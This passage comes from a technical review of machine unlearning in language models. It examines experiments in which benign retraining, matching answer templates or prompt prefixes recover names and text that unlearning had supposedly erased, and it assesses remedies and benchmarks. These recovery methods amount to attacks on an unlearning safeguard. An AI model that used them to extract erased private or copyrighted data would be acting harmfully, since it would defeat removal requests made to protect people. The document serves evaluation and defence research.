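The researchers repeated the test on checkpoints from different stages of unlearning. The success rate was above 70% after shallow unlearning and fell as the unlearning went deeper. With ten questions, 70% means seven right answers, so the exact rate is uncertain. Deeper unlearning may have removed more of the knowledge, or it may only have made the knowledge harder to reach with this text. A wrong answer at one point in the retraining doesn't show that the name is gone, because further retraining can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as it did with Umbridge.

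Hu and colleagues report no control for this experiment using a model never trained on Harry Potter. One would have been hard to find, because the ordinary Llama 2 can already identify Hermione. The missing control matters less than usual here, because a model new to the series could learn from the edited novel that Harry has a clever friend but would be unlikely to produce the name Hermione Granger. The result is good evidence that Eldan and Russinovich's method had suppressed the name in this model rather than removed it.

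In a variation, the researchers deleted only the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" and left the surnames in. The unlearned model had called Harry's friends Sarah and Tomas, but after retraining it named them as Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. This is a single printed example, and the surnames were a large hint to a model that had once known the full names.

### Recovering the exact words of a novel

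Hu and colleagues also tested whether general facts about the characters could bring back passages from the books. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorize eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then made it unlearn them. They then retrained it on an overview that GPT-4 wrote of Harry, Ron and Hermione, which covers their birthdays, wands and personalities but contains no text from the eight paragraphs. For each of 15 passages of 80 words, they gave the model the first half and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original.

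The scores rose substantially after retraining, especially for models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. One prompt was a sentence about letters from Harry's friends, cut off just before Hermione's name, and the retrained model completed it word for word. The model failed on a prompt about the murder of a character named Cedric, responding with a different part of the memorized text, in which Harry's owl hoots with a beak full of frog. Retraining had restored some of the text but had not always connected it to the right prompt.

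The researchers used the same overview to train a control, a Llama 2 model that had not memorized the paragraphs. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.1446 before training and 0.1407 after. The overview therefore taught it nothing about the passages' wording, so the words that returned in the other model must have survived unlearning in its weights.

The experiment is less informative about which unlearning methods are weakest. Recovery was strongest after gradient ascent and NPO, but these had the lowest learning rates (2 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient difference) and may have changed the model less. The model had also been fine-tuned on the passages shortly before, so the result may not apply to what Llama 2 learned in pretraining.

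Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on TOFU using Phi-1.5 rather than Llama 2, and their never-trained control recovered nothing.

### How "Anthony" brought back "Mark"

To study why benign relearning works, Hu and colleagues built an artificial case with Llama 2 7B. They made a dataset of long lists of common English first names, such as "James John Robert Michael", and inserted the pair "Anthony Mark" at several random positions in the lists that the model would later have to forget. They fine-tuned the model until it had memorized the dataset, then made it unlearn the lists containing that pair until it never produced the pair.

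The retraining data consisted of the forgotten lists, each cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared. The model was then tested on 100 shuffled lists of names ending in "Anthony" to count how often the pair reappeared.

The probability that a model writes the pair after a list *x* is the product of two probabilities:

*P*(Anthony Mark | *x*) = *P*(Anthony | *x*) · *P*(Mark | *x*, Anthony)

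Unlearning lowered the probability of "Anthony" and the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony". The retraining text trains the model to raise only the first, but the loss on "Mark" fell together with the loss on "Anthony". If the two changes had been separate in the weights, "Mark" would have stayed unlikely after "Anthony".

How often the pair came back depended on how many times it had occurred in the original data and on how long the retraining lasted:

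| Length of retraining | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

With seven repetitions, the model recovered the pair every time after 17 steps, but with one repetition it never did. The control, an ordinary Llama 2 that had never seen the lists, again did not produce the pair before or after training on the shortened lists.

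Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning one item helps to recover another if the original data linked them strongly. That fits the Hermione result, because her name occurs near Harry's and Ron's throughout the novels. By the same reasoning, a detail that occurred only once in the training data, such as a private person's address, should be harder to recover with related text. When a pair had occurred only once, up to 17 steps of training on these lists did not restore it, but this doesn't prove that unlearning had removed it. The unaltered model may also have learned a single occurrence less firmly.

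The researchers then varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | Prompts on which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

They describe the order as one of relatedness to the forgotten data, but it is not obvious what kind of relatedness matters. The Japanese text contains the word "Anthony" and did no better than gibberish. The list of women's names doesn't include "Anthony", but it is a list of English first names like the forgotten data, and it did about twice as well. Similarity of form would explain this difference at least as well as shared content.

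### The BLUR benchmark and its confounds

In 2025, several of the same researchers published BLUR, a benchmark that compares retraining texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text described Harry himself, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that printers use as filler. According to Yoon and colleagues, BLUR reported that models recovered more of the forgotten material when the retraining text was more relevant, and attributed this to the topic the two shared.

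In February 2026, Yoon and colleagues argued that two features of the design could have produced the order even if topic had no effect. BLUR trained each model for one pass over its text, but the texts differed in length, so models trained on longer texts received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it only at the end could catch the peak for one text and miss it for another.

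They repeated the comparison with the same number of updates for every text, measured recovery after each update and reported the highest value. For Harry Potter, they used the Llama 2 7B base model, up to 30 updates and BLUR's 200 questions. Filler text now produced about as much recovery as text about Harry Potter or about wizards. On the benchmark's other two subjects, which were tested on other models, the advantage of the most relevant text also shrank.

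The correction for training length is clearly right. Taking the highest value is more debatable, because the best of 30 noisy measurements will tend to be too high for every text, which can hide real differences between the texts. The choice of ROUGE-L is also a problem. Yoon and colleagues followed BLUR in using it to compare each answer with the model's answer before unlearning. Gradient ascent can reduce a model's output to gibberish, and almost any further training might make it write ordinary sentences again. Those sentences would share more words with the original answers even if their facts were wrong. Although mock Latin can't have taught Llama 2 anything about Harry Potter, some of what it restored may have been fluency rather than knowledge.

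### Two ways of retraining the TOFU checkpoint

Yoon and colleagues thought that shared sentence form mattered more than shared topic, and used TOFU to separate the two. They started from the TOFU checkpoint and made it forget the ten authors of the 5% split. The test questions asked for those authors' full names, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. They prepared two sets of questions and answers for retraining:

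- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born or which awards another author had won.
- **Same form:** questions that also ask for a full name, but about authors the model was supposed to keep. One asks for the name of an author born in Taipei, and the answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

To measure how similar two texts are in form, they used the Levenshtein distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

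similarity(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

For example, "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" both have 12 characters, counting spaces, and differ by four substitutions, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. The average similarity to the test set was 0.4513 for the same-form set and 0.2349 for the same-topic set. This is a crude measure of syntax, since it compares characters rather than grammar, but the same-form set was also much closer on two other measures based on parts of speech.

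The difference in recovery was large. The table shows one set of results and the retain model's results. Each figure is the share of test questions the model answered with the right full name.

| Retraining steps | Unlearned model, same topic | Unlearned model, same form | Retain model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

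The same-form set contains none of the forgotten names, and nobody could guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from a date and a city, as the retain model's scores of zero confirm. Of the relearning experiments on Llama 2, this one gives the clearest evidence that unlearning had only suppressed what it was supposed to remove.

The zeros in the same-topic column are surprising because that set contains the names. One of its answers gives Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, and the test question is who was born there. Evidently neither the unlearned model nor the retain model learned to supply the name when given the birthplace. If a shared topic were enough to restore erased knowledge, training on this set should have done so easily.

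Retraining on the same-form set also brought back more names when the researchers unlearned with NPO or SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set. It suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but retraining fully restored them.

Models trained to refuse, through "I don't know" training or DPO, also stopped giving the names early in unlearning. They recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of retraining, while models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. One would expect this if refusal training mostly teaches a model to give a different answer without removing the old one.

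Yoon and colleagues used LoRA for the unlearning in their main experiments. This left the original weights, which held the facts, unchanged, so it's hardly surprising that further training could recover the facts. However, the same-form set also worked better than the same-topic set when the unlearning had changed all of the model's weights, so that result doesn't depend on using LoRA. They also report that retraining with LoRA brought names back faster than retraining all the weights, but this comparison is less reliable because the learning rate for LoRA was 50 times higher.

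### Why sentence form had such a large effect

TOFU's questions about names all look alike, and so do the answers. Most begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and only the last few words contain the secret. Yoon and colleagues split each answer into the stock phrase, which they call the template, and the name, or keyword. They then compared the average losses on the two parts:

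loss ratio = *L*(template) / *L*(keyword)

The ratio rose throughout unlearning, so the model was unlearning the stock phrase faster than the name. Every example in the group trained the model not to produce the same phrase, but each name appeared in only a few examples. The model stopped giving the names largely because it could no longer begin the sentence leading up to them.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding the start of the answer, up to the word "is", after the question in the prompt. The unlearned model then supplied the right name about 90% of the time, without any retraining. Training on questions of the same form has a similar effect because it teaches the model to start its answers the old way again.

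This also changes how serious the failure looks, because anyone who guessed how the answers began could have extracted the names with a prompt. Unlearning left the names intact and disrupted the phrases around them. That finding is secure for these questions, but it may partly reflect how GPT-4 wrote TOFU, and a benchmark with less uniform answers might give a different result.

Yoon and colleagues point out that a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could block training data about a person it had been asked to forget, but would find it much harder to block harmless questions about other people that have the same wording.

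### The same test with Harry Potter

Yoon and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment on knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. They applied gradient ascent to the Llama 2 7B base model, using trivia and fan discussions about Harry Potter, and tested the model on ten questions with similar wording, such as "What is Grimmauld Place?" For the same-topic set, they used BLUR's overview of the main characters. For the same-form set, they had GPT-4o write questions and answers about other fictional worlds, including *The Lord of the Rings*, *Star Wars* and Sherlock Holmes. GPT-4o also graded the model's answers.

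Retraining on the overview had little effect, although the overview fully or partly answers five of the ten questions. Retraining on the questions about other worlds raised the scores sharply, sometimes above the model's scores before unlearning.

That last detail suggests that not all of the rise was recovered knowledge. Unlearning can't have left the model knowing more than it did at the start, so some of the improvement must have come from learning to answer trivia questions well. This is plausible for a base model, which hasn't been trained for conversation.

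The new answers could also serve as patterns for guessing. One describes 221B Baker Street as a residence in London, the detective's home and office. Swapping in the new names gives a fairly good answer about Grimmauld Place, also a house in London. Another explains that Bilbo's ring makes its wearer invisible, and one test question is about the Invisibility Cloak, whose name already contains the answer.

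Yoon and colleagues lacked a never-trained model to show how far such guessing could go. The Harry Potter test supports their argument about form, since the overview contained real answers and still had little effect. But it is much weaker evidence than the TOFU test that knowledge survived.

### Where the dispute stands

The TOFU experiment shows that shared topic isn't the main cause in every case, but it doesn't establish that shared form always is. The overview in Hu and colleagues' passage experiment reads like an encyclopedia entry and nothing like Rowling's narrative prose, yet the memorized passages came back, so shared form is an unlikely explanation there. Shared topic may not be the explanation either. Hu and colleagues retrained that model only on facts about the characters, and unrelated text might have revived the passages too, as filler text apparently did in Yoon and colleagues'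 version of BLUR.

BLUR's Harry Potter texts can't show which of the two explanations is right. On Yoon and colleagues' measure, the texts score 0.1894, 0.1767 and 0.1818 for similarity to the forgotten text, in order from most to least relevant. Mock Latin also scores 0.18, so scores this low probably mean no real similarity in form. The three texts are equally poor matches, which is consistent with their roughly equal effects but doesn't show that a closer match would have worked better.

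Both groups found that the knowledge was still there, and each group's best evidence comes from an experiment with a never-trained control. They disagree about what kind of text brings the knowledge back. An experiment to settle this would vary topic and form independently, use forgotten text that is less repetitive than TOFU's, and include both unrelated text and a never-trained model.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

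If unlearning targets a repeated phrase instead of the name that follows it, varying the wording should make it target the name. Yoon and colleagues call this syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question about a forgotten author's name in several ways, discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar, and ran the unlearning on the result. One new question is whether the reader has any idea of the name of a writer born in Tel Aviv on a certain day. In the examples they print, the answers keep their original wording.

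The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the same-form retraining questions and the forget set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the new forget set, retraining no longer brought back any names. Supplying the start of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none at later steps. This second result is more impressive because the researchers had not rewritten the answers, and the prompt still used their original opening.

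Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to other knowledge, probably because the model needed fewer steps to forget. The average score on retained authors was 0.31 with paraphrasing and 0.16 with the forget set's original wording. For real authors, the scores were 0.49 and 0.40, and for world facts they hardly differed. On retained authors, 0.31 is still a poor score. The model's ROUGE-L score on them was 0.41, while the TOFU checkpoint could reproduce its answers almost perfectly. The smaller Llama 3 8B wrote paraphrases that worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so paraphrasing need not be expensive.

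Passing the original test shows that the remedy blocked one way of recovering the names, but not that the names were gone. The retraining used the same fixed-form questions as before, and the new forget set was designed to differ from them. An attacker could instead retrain the model on questions about other authors in equally varied wording. A stronger claim would require testing other ways of recovering the names.

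### Retraining DareU on the forget set

In their May 2026 study, Lu and colleagues tested DareU, the method that rewards a model for answers a classifier can't trace to the forgotten data, on Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen3-8B. They retrained the unlearned model on the forget set itself and report that DareU prevents rapid recovery of the forgotten knowledge. They take this, along with other tests, as evidence of "genuine unlearning".

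The training data here contain all the answers, so this is not benign relearning. Slow relearning is therefore evidence of removal only if a model retrained without the forgotten authors learns them just as slowly. The truth ratios in the same study are another reason for caution, since they were still far from the retrained model's.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on a model's internal activations rather than the retraining text. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and checked their remedy on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. None of these is a Llama 2 model, so the explanation is only a hypothesis about Llama 2.

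They ran the forget set through the model, recorded its activations and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these varied most. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. The many remaining ones, the minor components, each accounted for very little. The researchers then measured how far the activations moved along each direction during unlearning and how much of that movement retraining reversed:

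recovery = (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *o*)

Here *o*, *u* and *r* are the positions along one direction in the original, unlearned and retrained models. If unlearning moves the activations from 5 to 1 and retraining moves them back to 4.6, recovery is (1 − 4.6) / (1 − 5), or 0.9.

Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of this movement. Along the minor components, unlearning changed little, but the changes lasted better. They also derived an approximate formula for recovery after *T* steps of retraining:

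recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · *σ*² · *T*)

The variance along the direction is *σ*², and *c* is a positive constant. If *c* · *σ*² is 0.5 for a dominant component, recovery after ten steps is 1 − exp(−5), or more than 99%. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, it is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5%.

The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the forgotten text. Text with the same subject or the same wording as the forget set could plausibly share those directions, so the formula is compatible with either side of the dispute.

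The remedy is to subtract the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the dates of twentieth-century events, using Deeb and Roger's split. They had the model unlearn all the dates, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The original model's accuracy was 68.4%. The table shows results for RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for forgotten text toward a random vector. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

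| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with the new remedy | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% |

Plain RMU lost almost all of its effect, even though the retraining data did not contain the tested dates. The new remedy alone helped only moderately, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. This still supports the explanation, because CIR also steers unlearning away from the dominant components. The combination lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 57.2%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

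This design uses the split between the dates in place of a control model never trained on them. That is a reasonable substitute when accuracy rises, because learning one date shouldn't help a model guess another. Low accuracy shows only that this amount of retraining failed. Under the researchers' formula, recovery along the minor components is slow but keeps growing with more steps. They argue that a longer attack would still fail because the updates along those components largely cancel out across different examples.

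## How far the Llama 2 findings hold for other models

Most of the evidence that unlearning left knowledge in Llama 2 comes from two subjects, Harry Potter and TOFU's invented authors, and the peculiarities of each may have affected the results. Researchers have since run similar tests on other subjects and on newer models, including Yi-6B, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

### What is peculiar to each subject

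The Harry Potter audits had no otherwise identical Llama 2 trained without the novels to compare against, and material about Harry Potter is spread across the web. There was also no complete public test set, so auditors mostly wrote their own questions, and their percentages can't be compared directly.

MUSE's books task has the missing control, but it tests the removal of knowledge learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) points out this limitation in both MUSE and TOFU.

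TOFU's uniform wording may have made forgotten names unusually easy to bring back. The benchmark also gives the unlearning method the exact questions and answers that the model learned. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested unlearning without this help. They had the TOFU checkpoint write its own questions about an author, answer them, and keep the pairs it consistently agreed with. They used 20 of these pairs as the forget set. With NPO and a retain loss, the average probability of the original answers fell from 0.99 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 with TOFU's own 20 pairs. Larger self-written sets improved forgetting, but for most methods they also damaged the model. A company asked to make its model forget a real person would be closer to this situation than to the standard benchmark.

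### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

In a direct comparison, Ma and colleagues also found that knowledge about people was easier to unlearn when the model had acquired it through fine-tuning than through pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found the same thing in two models that process images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They paired real faces with synthetic people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then fine-tuned the models on the invented half of each pair. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the fine-tuned material collapsed within the first pass, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The comparison doesn't show that the stage of training caused the difference, because famous landmarks probably appeared in the models' training data far more often than the invented ones.

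They also give a theoretical argument. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle be unlearned at no cost by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that

loss of other knowledge ≥ *μγ*² / (2*K*²) − *ε*₀*γ* / *K*

Here *γ* is how far the score on the target must fall, and *μ*, *K* and *ε*₀ are constants from the proof. With made-up values of 1, 1 and 0.1 for these constants, the lower bound on the loss is 0.075 when *γ* is 0.5 and 0.4 when *γ* is 1. The bound is above zero only if *γ* exceeds 2*Kε*₀/*μ*, so the result depends on the assumptions. Going back to the original Llama 2 wouldn't avoid a loss on TOFU either, since it would also remove the model's knowledge of the authors it is supposed to remember.

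Retraining results are less consistent. Deeb and Roger's study included one set of facts taught by fine-tuning, random birthdays. After two of their three unlearning methods, retraining on some of the birthdays recovered less than 35% of the lost knowledge of the others. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but caution that they tried only one such dataset. On TOFU, by contrast, retraining Llama 2 on questions of the same form recovered up to 80% of the forgotten names.

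If facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, a method that fails to remove them from Llama 2 will probably fail on pretrained knowledge too.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first appeared May 2025) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by two criteria. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too. It is reversible if a short round of retraining brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

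They also measure how far unlearning moves a model's activations. For each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, and record how far the average activation has shifted along each. They combine the two shifts into one distance, so shifts of 3 and 4 give √(3² + 4²) = 5. The mean PCA distance is the average of these distances over all the layers. They also check whether the main direction has turned, whether the model still treats the same inputs as similar, and how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

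Most of their experiments tested unlearning of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. After a single unlearning request, accuracy fell modestly, and retraining mostly restored it. They then made 100 requests in a row using gradient ascent. Each pair in the table gives the value after unlearning, then the value after retraining on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

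| Learning rate | Forget set accuracy | Retain set accuracy | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% / 80.8% | 14.4% / 65.2% | 9.6 / 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% / 80.0% | 6.2% / 65.0% | 11.5 / 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% / 2.1% | 0% / 1.8% | 133.2 / 104.6 |

All three models appear badly damaged if judged by their accuracy after unlearning. The first two recovered with retraining but the third did not, and its much larger distance was a sign of this before retraining began.

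Without retraining, Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the material from another Yi-6B model, to which they had applied 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

| Attempt at recovery | Forget set accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
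| Retraining on unrelated text | 65.7% |
| Retraining on retained text | 75.9% |
| Retraining on the forget set | 78.2% |

An auditor who tried only rounding and prompts would have concluded that the material was gone. Rounding tends to undo only small updates, and 100 rounds of gradient ascent had presumably made large updates.

Recovery depended heavily on the amount of retraining text. With a tenth as much, retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3%, while retraining on retained or unrelated text restored almost none.

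It is less clear what retraining restored. Gradient ascent had destroyed both the model's general ability and its performance on the forget set, and both came back. Predicting code or the abstract of a scientific paper depends largely on general skill, so a model that had never seen these texts might also score well. Xu and colleagues define recovery by comparison with the original model and don't report a control model that was never trained on the texts. Their experiment shows that a score of zero can be temporary, but it provides weaker evidence than the TOFU experiment with authors' names that specific facts survived.

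Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern as Yi-6B. At a moderate learning rate, gradient ascent lowered its score from 76.4% to 0.4%, and retraining raised it to 76.5%. At a higher learning rate, the score stayed at zero after retraining. Four newer methods, including RMU, left Yi-6B with between 36% and 49% on the forget set at the lowest learning rate, and retraining raised this to between 75% and 80%.

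The PCA distance doesn't carry over as well. The chat version of Llama 3 8B lost all its accuracy at a distance of 1.8, while Qwen3-14B still scored 75% at a distance of 26. After NPO at a high learning rate, the same Llama 3 model had a distance of just 1.3, yet retraining raised its accuracy only from 21% to 44%. The measure may help compare runs on one model with one method, but there is no general threshold for lasting erasure.

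Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the ideal outcome using WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. On Yi-6B, it cut forget set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised this to only 31.5%. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", but the retraining did not include the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Retain set accuracy had also fallen by 14 points, which is not negligible.

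### Resistance that is really collapse

A model can also resist relearning because it is too damaged to learn much. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September, offer a way to detect this. Their main measure, CoFi, records how sensitive the loss on a body of text is to each weight, by averaging the squared gradients. If *F* is the list of these sensitivities before unlearning and *F*′ the list afterwards, the shift is

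ΔCoFi = 100% × ‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖

They calculate it for the forgotten material, closely related material the model should keep, and general text. A large shift on general text suggests broad damage.

Researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They then retrained 11 of the resulting models with the same limited budget.

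| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained on forgotten material |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | three methods | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed, general text mostly unaffected | RMU, NPO, DPO and two variants | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

The last column is misleading on its own, because the models that collapsed and those that hardly changed both look the most robust. The methods in the first row had not made the model forget anything, so it had nothing to regain. Gradient ascent had made the model collapse, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on ordinary Wikipedia text about a thousandfold. RMU kept the model usable, but the model regained 27 points.

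A low recovery figure therefore means little unless the model has first forgotten the material and can still do other things. Even then, CoFi can't show that the knowledge is gone. Ataee and Triantafillou say a shift may reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses the knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou's results also differ between the two subjects used with Llama 2. On TOFU, most methods produced almost no shift. Unlearning the Harry Potter novels in MUSE's books task produced clear shifts. With NPO, for example, the shift was 13.29% on the forgotten text and 0.03% on related text. They suggest that undoing a small fine-tuning run may require little change, whereas removing a whole subject requires more. A near-zero shift on TOFU could therefore mean either that unlearning worked or that it failed.

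### Newer test models and BLADE

Many researchers now run TOFU on other models. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses Phi-1.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B. Researchers still use Llama 2, mainly for older benchmarks and comparisons. *LUNE* (2025) runs TOFU on Mistral 7B but uses Llama 2 7B for KnowUnDo, a benchmark on copyright and privacy. Yoon and colleagues started from the Llama 2 TOFU checkpoint as recently as February 2026.

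One advantage of Llama 2 is that it came out before TOFU, so its pretraining data can't have included the benchmark's invented authors. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee this for models released later. If a newer model was pretrained on the biographies, its retain model is no longer a clean control.

Rankings of unlearning methods may not carry over from Llama 2 either. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat KL minimization on LLaVA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but lost by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B but affected related knowledge in Zephyr 7B at least as much as the knowledge it targeted.

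The finding that fine-tuning mostly changes how Llama 2 retrieves knowledge has some support elsewhere. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning in five languages and found that they stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. This is consistent with knowledge being suppressed rather than removed, although early layers that process a question in the same way may not contain its answer.

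Researchers now test unlearning on a mixture of models. For example, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) tested BLADE, a method from August 2026, by running TOFU on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and KnowUnDo on the Llama 2 7B chat model. They list Llama 2 7B for both MUSE tasks, but say they used the models MUSE supplies, and those for the books task are based on ICLM-7B.

BLADE alternates between repairing retained knowledge and making the model uncertain about the forget set. Its forgetting loss for each token is

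max(0, 0.7 · log *V* − *H*)

*V* is the size of the vocabulary and *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. Once *H* reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss is zero and no longer pushes the entropy higher. With Llama 2's vocabulary, that threshold is equivalent to a choice among about 1,400 equally likely tokens. An ordinary model's prediction of the next word in a biography is never that uncertain, and BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with strings that aren't words.

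The table compares BLADE with models that never trained on the forget set. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Never trained on it | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1% split, probability of forgotten answers | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| TOFU 1% split, ROUGE-L on forgotten answers | 0.414 | 0.038 |
| TOFU 1% split, combined score | 0.655 | 0.808 |
| MUSE books, knowledge of the novels | 0.303 | 0.089 |
| MUSE books, retained knowledge | 0.687 | 0.638 |
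| MUSE books, combined score | 0.739 | 0.818 |

BLADE's combined scores are higher than those of the models it is supposed to resemble. The scores reward forgetting as much as possible rather than matching a model that never learned the material. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that an obvious non-answer is safer than a plausible made-up answer. That may be true for some uses, but a non-answer also reveals what the developer erased.

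Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested relearning on TOFU by training the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average, and the score of PDU, the strongest competing method, fell by 61%. The test used only one random seed, and the retraining data contained the answers, so some of the fall would occur in any model. But BLADE leaves the knowledge in the frozen weights by design, because it trains only a small set of added LoRA weights. The researchers mention as a benefit that switching these off leaves the original model intact.

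### Attempts at real removal

One way to avoid surviving traces is to discard the old weights, as with the imitator that started from random weights in Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment with Korean. A developer could unlearn a model and then train a new one from scratch on its outputs. Knowledge that stays in the first model's weights but never appears in its outputs should have little way of reaching the second.

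Distillation (training one model to imitate another) doesn't prevent retraining from restoring accuracy if the model keeps its old weights. Xu and colleagues tested UnDIAL, in which a model learns from an adjusted version of its own predictions. At the lowest learning rate, retraining raised accuracy on the forget set from 46.5% to 79.5%, slightly above the original model's. Even at the highest rate, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 61.3%.

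A fresh model would also learn whatever knowledge still appears in its teacher's outputs. A student of the WHP model could learn Hedwig's name if the training prompts included trivia questions. It would also have to learn everything else from scratch, so the compute required should be much closer to that of pretraining than to that of the WHP erasure. The models in the Korean experiment were too small to show how well the approach would work at the size of Llama 2.

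Filtering the data before pretraining avoids hidden traces because the model never learns the material. However, the developer has to decide in advance what to exclude and find every copy. A later removal request would mean pretraining again. The model could still learn the same facts from other sources, such as the fan wiki that MUSE's control model trained on.

*Co-LMLM* (2026) tries to keep facts out of the weights by storing them in an external knowledge base. For TOFU, it adds the invented authors' biographies to a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, so deleting an author's entries could be enough to make the model forget that author. The model has only 360 million weights, and it is fine-tuned on TOFU's questions and answers, which could let some facts into the weights. Retraining it after the deletion and comparing it with a similarly retrained model that never saw those authors would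 show whether any facts had got in.
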